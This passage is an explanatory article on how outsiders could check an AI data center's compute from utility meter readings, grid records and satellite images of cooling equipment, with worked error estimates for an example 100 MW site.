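# Checking AI data-center activity with evidence the host does not control

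## Why check a data center from outside?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run AI systems. The chips' work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single step of arithmetic on numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Policy researchers care how many operations go into training a system because the total is a rough proxy for how capable and how risky the system will be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of the eight set thresholds, and their outright bans on training runs begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To enforce any such limit, somebody has to find out what a given site has been doing.

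The simplest way to find out what a data center is doing is to ask the host, meaning the company or state that runs or shelters it. A host might report how many chips of each model it has installed, how much electricity they used last month, how many operations they performed, and what kind of work they did, such as training a new model or inference (running a finished model to answer users). The checker is the outside party that tests such a report.

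The host of a data center administers all the systems that report its activity. Chip counts come from an inventory database, energy figures from meters on the power feeds inside the halls, operation counts from counters on the chips, and the description of the work from the software that schedules jobs. A checker could test each of these against the others, but anyone who controls the network that collects the readings can alter them together. For example, a host could hide a fifth of its chips by removing them from the inventory, reducing the energy and operation figures by a fifth, and deleting the matching jobs from the schedule. The altered figures would still agree with each other. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or compromise corrupts several supposedly separate checks at once.

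Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, rewrote the code on the small industrial computers that ran the machinery and hid the changes from the operator (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*). An early version closed the valves that fed uranium gas into the centrifuges. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, it first recorded the plant running normally, then replayed those values during the attack so that the operators noticed nothing. The legitimate control program also received pre-recorded inputs (Langner, 2011). Counting the machines could reveal a problem that extra control-room displays would have missed, since those displays would all have shown the recording. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* uses the number of cascades (linked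 groups of centrifuges) at work to infer that one module suffered a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010, with at least 11 cascades directly affected. The count could not establish the cause, because centrifuges of that type broke fairly often anyway. The parallel with a data center is also loose in one respect, because the operator at Natanz was the victim, whereas a host that wants to mislead a checker already has access to the systems it would tamper with.

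### From electricity to heat

A data center can be checked from outside because falsifying readings does not change how much energy enters the site or how much heat leaves it.

Electricity usually arrives from the grid through a utility meter, the billing meter where the electricity company's network meets the site. A site may also generate its own electricity, which may never pass through that meter. For example, the plans for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, start with on-site gas generation and add a grid connection later, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI. Most sites also keep backup generators, typically diesel.

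Inside the data center, transformers and converters lower the electricity to the voltages that chips need, losing a little of it in the process. The chips sit in racks, and AI racks are unusually dense. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 processors in a cabinet that is a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), while a rack in a conventional data center commonly draws about 10 kW.

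A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, which turns electrical energy into heat. The light pulses that carry results off the site by optical fiber take away almost no power compared with the megawatts (MW) coming in. The equipment doesn't lift anything, and it stores no energy beyond warming up slightly. So, after a short lag, practically all the electrical energy that enters the site becomes heat, including the energy that runs the pumps and fans.

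In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up heat, and passes it to a water loop that runs out of the computer halls. Epoch AI describes two common ways to release this heat into the air. In one, a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator) moves the heat into a second water loop that feeds a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. In the other, fans draw outside air directly over the chiller's coils, which loses much less water. Both methods need outdoor equipment for the last stage, called heat rejection, because so much heat comes from so small a space that blowing air out through the walls can't remove it. This equipment is large enough to show in satellite images. A site could also discharge warm water into a river, though that can harm wildlife and US law regulates it.

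For a site in steady operation the whole chain reduces to a line of bookkeeping:

electricity in = electricity for computing + electricity for cooling and losses ≈ heat out

Each term leaves traces outside the host's instruments, in the electricity company's accounts, surface temperatures and water use. The host can influence some of these traces more than others.

### Power, capacity and use

IT power is the electricity drawn by computing equipment, including servers, network and storage. Facility power is the electricity drawn by the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility energy divided by IT energy over some period, commonly a year. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all of the site's energy went to the computing equipment.

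Peak PUE is the same ratio calculated from capacities at maximum load, and it is easy to confuse with yearly PUE. For large AI sites, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4, the average of 1.44 from a sample of data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. Yearly PUE is often lower because designers size the cooling for the hottest days, and most days are cooler. A checker who divides a month's metered energy by a peak PUE will therefore tend to underestimate the energy the computers used.

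Chips differ so much that computing capacity needs its own unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one unit as the peak performance of a single H100. Epoch AI's database compares chips using 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, and one unit is about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second. The unit doesn't directly measure electricity use. For March 2026, Epoch AI lists the Abilene campus, with two buildings in operation, at 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. That is around 0.8 kW of IT power per unit, much less than a real H100 needs, because newer chips do more work per watt.

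An example site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 takes in 120 MW of electricity at full load and releases about 120 MW of heat. That PUE is at the efficient end of the range in Epoch AI's database, where facility power is 20 to 50 percent above IT power across 96 sites. If the site contains only H100s, each chip is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.14, taken from a reference design for newer Nvidia systems, to cover network switches and other shared equipment. This gives about 1.45 kW per chip, so 100 MW can power about 69,000 chips.

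That count depends on how much power is assigned to each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which would allow 77,000 chips in the example site. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW per chip, which would allow 100,000. These figures follow different conventions, so a checker comparing a host's chip count with its power capacity would need to know which one the host had used.

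The example site's 69,000 H100s have a theoretical peak of about 1.4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, the site would reach the lowest proposed ban threshold, 10^24 FLOP, in about two hours and the highest, 10^27 FLOP, in about 85 days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of peak speed, but a site of this size is clearly within the range the proposals address.

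All of these figures describe capacity, the most a site could draw or compute. Use is what it drew or computed over a stated period. If the example site ran at full capacity for a 30-day month, it would consume 86,400 megawatt-hours (MWh). Epoch AI reports that average consumption at large AI sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, or roughly 52,000 to 69,000 MWh for this site. A host that reported 55,000 MWh when the true figure was 68,000 would be hiding a great deal of computing. Its report would look ordinary, and counting the site's chillers would not expose the difference because chillers indicate only capacity.

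### Existence, operation, amount and kind

Verifying a data center can involve four separate questions: whether the site exists, whether it is running, how much it computes, and what kind of work it does. People often conflate these questions when they discuss verification, but evidence that settles one may be nearly useless for another.

A data center's existence is the easiest thing to check from outside, at least for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above about 10 MW, and the example site is ten times that size. Their estimate relies on a single open analysis and assumes no deliberate concealment. They do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the host has already declared a site, its existence is not in dispute.

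Heat and electricity use can show whether a site is running, since a site that draws almost no power from any source is not computing much. It is harder to tell how much a site is computing, because the same energy can support very different numbers of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power draw constrains it "only weakly" when it is the sole evidence. The kind of work is even harder to identify, because a hall full of chips can give off exactly the same heat whether it is simulating the weather or training a language model.

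A dishonest report about a declared site will most likely misstate the amount or kind of activity there, and these are harder to check with outside evidence than the other two.

### From missile treaties to AI proposals

The idea of checking a rival's claims without entering its territory comes from nuclear arms control, where methods that a state can use without the other side's permission are called "national technical means." Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, borrow the term and trace it to SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how the two powers checked each other's weapons. Under some treaties they relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to watch each other's deployed weapons. Under later ones, such as START, each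 side also declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the declaration with satellites and on-site inspections.

The treaty record is encouraging, as Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. Weaker predecessors did fail, however, including a nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Data centers also differ from what the treaties limited. Missile silos are large, fixed and countable from orbit, and the treaty restricted their number. A data center's buildings and chillers can also be counted, but they are only proxies for the quantity of interest.

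Wasil and colleagues apply the idea most directly to AI. Their national technical means include visible and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They regard infrared as particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. As a precedent for energy monitoring, they cite economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. They think a reasonably accurate energy total could give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP performed, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations, and they describe energy monitoring as "unproven in practice". They also list ways to evade each method, such as putting the data center inside a power plant, building it underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or using older or domestically made chips that never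 pass through customs.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of deploying visible and infrared satellite imaging as "High", and estimate that each would take less than a year to put into use. The rating means that they know of no major technological hurdle, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating does not cover how much the images would reveal, and they think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centers from other kinds. They also propose "power accounting", which compares the power the declared chips should draw with the actual draw, but warn that a mix of old and new chips, or of AI and other equipment, makes the comparison difficult.

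Their broader advice is to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers. A state could spread a training run over many small sites, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. This is a strong argument against relying on outside signals to find hidden sites, but a weaker one against using them to test a host's claims about a known 100 MW site.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are the most skeptical of the three. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programs. They class satellite and infrared images, open-source information and suppliers' records as supplements to these six, either too limited in scope to complete any part of the task or clearly open to circumvention. They see some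 indirect value in the supplements, because evading them can expose the host in other ways. For example, a host that hides a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone there may reveal it.

Baker and colleagues' main scheme includes power measurement, using sensors inside the data center on equipment that both sides have vetted. They think small margins of error may require one sensor per chip, while one per server rack may be enough if the checker can accept larger errors. At the example site, one per chip would mean building, installing and protecting about 69,000 devices from tampering. A single utility meter, already in place, covers all 69,000 chips, but its reading also includes the power used by the chillers, pumps and lights.

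## How precisely do utility meters and grid records measure a site's electricity use?

The utility meter at a large site is a small electronic instrument that does not carry the site's full current. If the example site takes its 120 MW from a 138-kilovolt (kV) transmission line, each of the line's three conductors carries about 500 amperes, far more than a meter can handle. Instrument transformers therefore scale down the current and voltage. A current transformer on each conductor produces a small current in fixed proportion to the large one, and a voltage transformer does the same for voltage. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) sets rules for the meters that the Texas grid operator reads directly. For these meters, current transformers must deliver 5 amperes at their rated load, and voltage transformers typically deliver 115 volts.

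With current transformers rated for 600 amperes, the example site's meter would receive about 4.2 amperes at 115 volts from each conductor, or roughly 1.4 kW in all. The meter multiplies voltage (v) by current (i) many times in each cycle, adds the three conductors together and accumulates the result:

energy = current ratio × voltage ratio × total over time of (v₁i₁ + v₂i₂ + v₃i₃)

Here the current ratio is 120 and the voltage ratio about 693, so the site draws about 83,000 times the power that reaches the meter. A mistake in these ratios would distort the reading far more than any imprecision in the meter. If a technician entered the current transformers as 500-ampere models, the meter would understate the site's consumption by 17 percent. ERCOT requires a calculation sheet for the multiplier.

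To measure correctly, a meter also needs one fewer measuring element than the circuit has wires, a rule known as Blondel's theorem. ERCOT accepts two current transformers on some three-wire connections. Where it does so on the transmission system, the utility must check every year that the power transformers behind the meter have no connection to ground, because current returning through the ground could go unmeasured.

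When the meter and the billing point are on opposite sides of a large transformer, the meter's software adds or subtracts the energy lost between them. Part of that loss is constant, and part grows with the square of the current. The transformer's owner, who may be the host, supplies the loss data, which can come from the manufacturer's test report or an independent laboratory.

ERCOT's meters record an energy total for every 15 minutes and store at least 45 days of these totals. At full load the example site would add 30 MWh per interval, and a 30-day month has 2,880 intervals. ERCOT's computers read the meters remotely, set their clocks and retrieve logs of events such as power failures, clock changes, reprogramming and the loss of voltage on one conductor. For most customers, the utility collects the meter readings and forwards them to ERCOT. Under ERCOT's rules (ERCOT 2008), only transmission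 owners and distribution providers may supply it with settlement data. In both cases the readings reach ERCOT without passing through the host's computers.

### The error budget

Standards bodies sort meters into accuracy classes. A class 0.2 meter reads within 0.2 percent of the true value at full load. ANSI's current code, C12.1-2024, has classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It incorporates the older C12.20 standard, which ERCOT's guide still cites. The international standard, IEC's *Electricity metering equipment* (2020), has the same three classes. ERCOT requires the meters it approves to be class 0.2 and their instrument transformers to be class 0.3, with class 0.15 transformers as an option.

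A reading therefore has at least three sources of error: the meter, the current transformers and the voltage transformers. If the three are independent, they are unlikely all to lean the same way, and the usual method is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47 percent

For the site's 120 MW load, the error is 0.56 MW. Each H100 accounts for 1.45 kW of IT power, or 1.74 kW with cooling and losses at the site's PUE of 1.2, so the error equals the power used by about 320 of the site's 69,000 chips. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.8 percent, or about 550 chips.

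| Meter class | Class of both transformer types | Error if independent | Error at 120 MW | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.66% | 0.79 MW | 450 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47% | 0.56 MW | 320 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.29% | 0.35 MW | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.23% | 0.28 MW | 160 |

A better meter helps little unless the transformers improve with it, since they contribute most of the error in the standard arrangement.

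Measuring for longer doesn't shrink these errors much, because a transformer that reads 0.2 percent high today will probably read 0.2 percent high all month. On a true monthly consumption of 68,000 MWh, an error of 0.47 percent is about 320 MWh. The host in the earlier example, which reported 55,000 MWh, was hiding 13,000 MWh, about 40 times as much. A steady error also largely cancels when a checker compares one month with the next, so the checker can detect changes smaller than the meter's accuracy class.

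The accuracy classes apply only when the load suits the equipment. ERCOT warns that small loads may fall outside a current transformer's demonstrated accuracy range. A campus that opens its first 5 MW hall on current transformers sized for 120 MW could therefore have less accurate readings in its first months than later.

### What grid operators record separately

The utility and the grid operator keep other records of the same electricity, mostly to keep the system stable. Their timing differs enormously.

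| Record | Typical timing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | A total every 15 minutes | One customer's connection |
| Substation telemetry | A reading every 2 to 10 seconds | Lines and transformers at a substation |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 readings a second | Selected lines and substations |
| Fault recorder | About 1,000 or more samples a second, for a short time after a trigger | The electrical waveform near a fault |
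| Regional power balance | A calculation every few seconds | Everything in one operator's area |
| Connection request | Once per project, with revisions | The most a customer expects to draw |
| Disturbance report | Weeks or months after a large event | The affected area |

Telemetry is the stream of readings that substations send to the control room. A phasor measurement unit records the size and timing of the voltage and current waves and stamps each reading with the time from navigation satellites, so operators can line up readings from places hundreds of kilometers apart. These units record fast changes that a 15-minute total does not show, including the power swings that some AI training produces, but a unit can separate a data center's load from others only if it measures the current on the line that feeds the data center.

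Substation readings provide a check on a data center's power draw that does not depend on the customer's meter. Apart from small losses, all the power that enters a substation leaves it. If the incoming lines carry 150 MW, other customers take 28 MW and losses account for 2 MW, the data center must be drawing about 120 MW. If the host had slowed its own meter, that meter would show less than this. The difference would have to be fairly large to stand out, because ERCOT's accuracy rules for billing meters do not apply to the instruments that utilities use for monitoring and control. An error of 1 percent on the incoming 150 MW would equal the draw of about 860 H100s.

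### Two mass disconnections in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers, and two accidents there produced unusually good public records of the data centers' load. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid.

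The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, investigated the incident and published its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* in January 2025. The review times each voltage dip to the millisecond and charts the load, frequency and voltage. The dips lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds. Load fell by about 1,260 MW at the third dip and did not recover for hours. NERC established that the lost load was all data centers and that the customers' own equipment had disconnected it.

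Investigators had to talk to the owners to learn why. The data centers had switched to batteries and backup generators, as designed. Many used a control that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* implies an average of 25 MW per site, given the total loss of 1,500 MW. NERC's review has no figures for individual sites. The utility could probably have produced them, since even 15-minute readings would show which customers had dropped off for hours.

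A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230 kV line in the same area. Wharton (2026) describes it in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides for PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Virginia to Illinois. The slides include preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. About 3,800 MW moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. PJM also lists a loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025.

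The 2026 slides make it possible to compare separate records of one event:

| Record | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load across PJM's region | 99,984 MW | 96,205 MW | 3,779 MW |
| Load in Dominion's zone | 17,448 MW | 13,579 MW | 3,869 MW |
| Dominion's two waves, added together | | | 4,069 MW |

The highest and lowest totals differ by 290 MW, more than twice the example site's 120 MW draw. Some of that difference may be real, because load could have returned between the waves or changed elsewhere in the region. The times also disagree, since PJM's load had reached 96,205 MW by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Regional totals like these are precise enough to confirm that thousands of megawatts left the grid, but not to check a single site of this size.

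Records from closer to the sites are much more specific. Dominion traced the losses to two clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, and found that one data center had fed current back into the short circuit. The utility could evidently distinguish at least that site from its neighbors, although the slides do not name it.

Outsiders could detect the event without the utility's help. When load disappears suddenly, generators briefly produce too much power and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. According to Owens, a private sensor network run by Ting Labs recorded the rise and voltage effects across the eastern grid. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz in 2026 and 60.047 in 2024, a rise of very roughly 0.024 to 0.031 hertz for each 1,000 MW lost. At that ratio, shutting down the example site would raise the frequency by 0.003 or 0.004 hertz, too little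 to distinguish from the grid's ordinary fluctuations.

Both accidents also show a limit of any grid record. The backup systems are meant to keep the servers running, so a data center can compute normally while drawing no power from the grid. For electricity generated on site, a checker needs other evidence, such as fuel deliveries.

### Contracted power and actual load

Utilities also know how much power a data center has asked for, and these figures are often easier to find than consumption. They can be wildly different from it. Data Center Dynamics reports that Dominion had 40,000 MW of contracted data-center power in December 2024, up 88 percent since July of that year. Yet the highest loads that Dominion's 2026 slides give for its four main data-center clusters add up to only about 7,300 MW:

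- Loudoun: 4,248 MW
- Prince William: 2,186 MW
- Mecklenburg: 519 MW
- East Richmond: 384 MW

The comparison is imperfect because the clusters peaked at different times and some data centers lie outside them. Even so, the contracted amount is more than five times the load a year and a half later. It is also well above the record load for all of the zone's customers, including homes and factories, which was 25,192 MW in July 2026.

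Much of the gap exists because developers secure power years before they need it. Some projects may never be built. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to weed out speculative requests. The US Energy Department also wants better tracking, and told federal regulators that continuously following whether projects enter service, shrink or fall through would help assign the cost of new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

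For a single site, a connection agreement still provides an upper limit for checking claims about grid power. If the example site's agreement allows 120 MW, a host that claims to draw 150 MW from the grid would need to explain the difference. The agreement cannot expose the more likely lie, a false figure for monthly use, because the site could use either 55,000 MWh or 68,000 MWh in a month without exceeding 120 MW.

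### Why a flat load does not identify AI

Few businesses use as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., so a 120 MW customer whose readings barely change from hour to hour is probably not an office park or a shopping center. It might be an AI data center, but it might also be a cryptocurrency mine. Mines tend to run day and night because their owners lose income whenever the machines stop.

An aluminum smelter has an even stronger reason to keep running, because the molten contents of its cells can solidify within hours of losing power. At about 14 MWh per tonne of metal, a 120 MW smelter would produce about 75,000 tonnes a year, a plausible output for a modest plant. A smelter is easy to recognize by other means, but a cryptocurrency mine is harder to distinguish from an AI data center because both are buildings full of chips and cooling equipment.

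An AI site that answers users' questions may draw more power during their waking hours, and a cryptocurrency mine may shut down for an afternoon when electricity is expensive. The shape of the 15-minute load curve is therefore weak evidence for or against AI activity.

A site's reaction to a grid fault also doesn't establish what kind of load it is. A later review, announced by NERC (2026), found that cryptocurrency mines also reduce their load when the voltage dips, and NERC's 2025 review mentions similar incidents with oil and gas equipment. The draft registration rules in Wharton's slides put AI, cryptocurrency mining and other data-center work into one category, "computational load", so a register based on them might not separate the three.

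Even at a declared site, a host could exploit this ambiguity by attributing 20 MW of the example site's draw to a nonexistent cryptocurrency mine behind the same meter. That power could run about 11,500 H100s, and the meter would show the same total whether the power went to a mine or to the H100s.

### Who may see the records

Utilities generally treat a customer's consumption as confidential, and official inquiries do not automatically change that. The governor of Texas ordered an audit of data centers in 2026. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the grid operator then asked developers for permission to disclose their answers. Five of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring of power consumption, but their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles.

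A host that wants to prove its honesty can allow the utility to disclose its interval readings. The utility should send them directly to the checker, because the host could edit any copy that passed through it. The host's consent gives less assurance when the host is a state that also controls the utility.

Government surveys are expanding, but they are more useful for statistics than for verification. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) began three pilot surveys in March and identified 196 companies with data centers in the areas surveyed. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the pilots were voluntary and asked each company for data on only one site. It also published a reply from the EIA's administrator, who said the agency planned a mandatory survey.

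On November 27, 2026, the agency proposed a yearly survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027 with about 1,400 respondents, and that the public can comment until January 26. The notice does not specify whether answers would be compulsory. The agency would publish only aggregate results, so a checker could not look up the example site. The answers would also come from the data centers, so they would be a second statement by the host rather than an independent measurement. They might still be useful to an authority with access to them, since a host that had given different figures to two bodies would have to explain the difference.

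Two other American measures collect data from utilities instead. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the agency to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its survey of the electricity industry. It also reports that federal regulators approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. That register would include the example site but not a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 8.7 MW with cooling and losses.

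The European Union's reporting requirements go further. Since 2024, its revised Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to submit their energy consumption and other figures to a European database every year. Data centers used for defense and civil protection are exempt. The public sees only aggregates, and the figures again come from the operators.

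### Estimates without meter readings

Researchers who cannot get meter data usually estimate electricity use from equipment or capacity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, combine shipments of computing equipment with models of how much electricity each device and its cooling consume. They estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030 (range 9.5 to 15.3 percent). This method suits national forecasts but is of little use for checking a single site.

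Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, work from individual sites. They compiled data on 403 very large US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mines, and used satellite images to validate the information. Their estimate of consumption from May 2024 to April 2025 is 93.66 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of MWh). It rests on a single assumed utilization rate of 0.663 for the whole sample, and the rounded averages reproduce it:

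403 sites × 40 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.663 ≈ 93.6 TWh

Satellite images can help confirm the number of sites and perhaps their capacity, but they don't measure how much of that capacity is used on average. Epoch AI's range for large AI sites is 60 to 80 percent. At those rates, the same 403 data centers would have consumed about 85 to 113 TWh.

Errors at individual sites can partly cancel in a national total because some sites run above the average and others below it. A checker who applied the formula to the example site would get about 57,000 MWh for a 30-day month, which is closer to the dishonest report of 55,000 MWh than to the true figure of 68,000 MWh.

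## What can ordinary satellite images show about a site's size and operation?

Anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a data center, but a checker usually needs consent to see its meter readings. The satellite's camera records reflected sunlight, so the image looks much like a photograph taken from an airplane. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, reports that commercial suppliers such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor charge roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and that older or coarser images are free. Satellites also don't need permission from the countries they photograph. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a state can refuse them its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

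### Recognizing a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's database, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. The hall is usually the largest building around and has a flat, pale roof, but this is a weaker clue because many warehouses fit the same description. Warehouses tend to have trucks and loading bays along their edges instead of machinery.

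How much an analyst can see depends on resolution, the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters. The Federation of American Scientists says identifying equipment requires 50 centimeters or finer, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or finer for counting the fans on a cooling unit.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | Complication |
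|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | A change between two dates | 10 m | Any large building project looks similar |
| Substation | Gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm | Often indoors in China and sometimes in the Gulf; may serve a neighbor |
| Backup generators | Plain rectangles in an even row, without fans | 50 cm | Look like shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Easy to confuse with other large fan units |
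| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |

A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across is 11 pixels wide at a resolution of 50 centimeters. A chiller fan one meter across is only two pixels wide, or about three at 30 centimeters. Both fans are smaller than one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

Finding an unknown site is harder than examining a declared one, whose address the checker already has. Epoch AI started from a news report that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and saw that they matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centers without such a lead, because the buildings may be too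 generic.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the heat from a large AI site leaves through its outdoor equipment, so the size of that equipment limits how much electricity the computers can use. Epoch AI turns this limit into an estimate in three steps:

cooling capacity = capacity of one unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

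For the first step, an analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts and measures its fans. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to features visible from above, such as its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It has one formula for air-cooled chillers, which uses the number of fans, and another for cooling towers.

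The formulas include a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites of the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence for another figure. If the example site had 110 MW of cooling capacity and an overhead of 1.1, the formulas would give the correct values of 100 MW for IT power and 120 MW for facility power.

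Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a rare test of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these measurements the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document for the site states the capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion allows 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, and one ton is 4,396 watts:

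144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the agreement depends on how the permit's water flow is converted to heat. The standard conversion assumes the water leaves the tower 10°F (5.6°C) cooler than it entered. If Google's engineers had designed for a drop of 15°F, the same flow would carry away about 318 MW.

The remaining steps are less reliable at Omaha. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Google may have installed spare towers in case some break down, or left room for chips that use more power. A photograph would look the same in either case. A checker who treated the cooling capacity as a direct measure of IT power would overestimate the building's IT power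 by a factor of more than two.

The model has done better at other sites. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and calls its estimates for them near-perfect. Where it has some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results fall between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these same reference data, and the largest error was higher before that tuning. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites whose data helped tune it, and its errors could easily be larger at new sites.

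Two wider error margins are probably better guides. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors as large as a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

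With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, the estimate for the example site could be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW of IT power, enough for 49,000 to 97,000 H100s. The site actually has 69,000. If the host left a fifth of them out of its report, the reported count would still be well within that range. The utility meter measures the site's draw to within about half a percent.

The model can also give a very wrong estimate when an analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), or 1,500 MW, for a single building. Epoch AI had reason to doubt that figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that only doubled a plausible number might have gone unnoticed.

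Standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings pose the opposite problem because they have no obvious fans outside for the model to count. Yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as the chips in each rack use more power. Until then, a lack of visible cooling is poor evidence that a building contains no AI chips.

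Other documents can narrow the estimate. In the US, air-quality permits often list the number and size of a site's diesel generators. Operators commonly match the generators' total capacity to the site's peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power, so a generator count may understate their peak load. Epoch AI considers an estimate based on a known number of chips more trustworthy than one based on cooling, but harder to obtain. It compares several methods where it can, as it did for the Stargate campus in Abilene.

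### Company announcements and dated images

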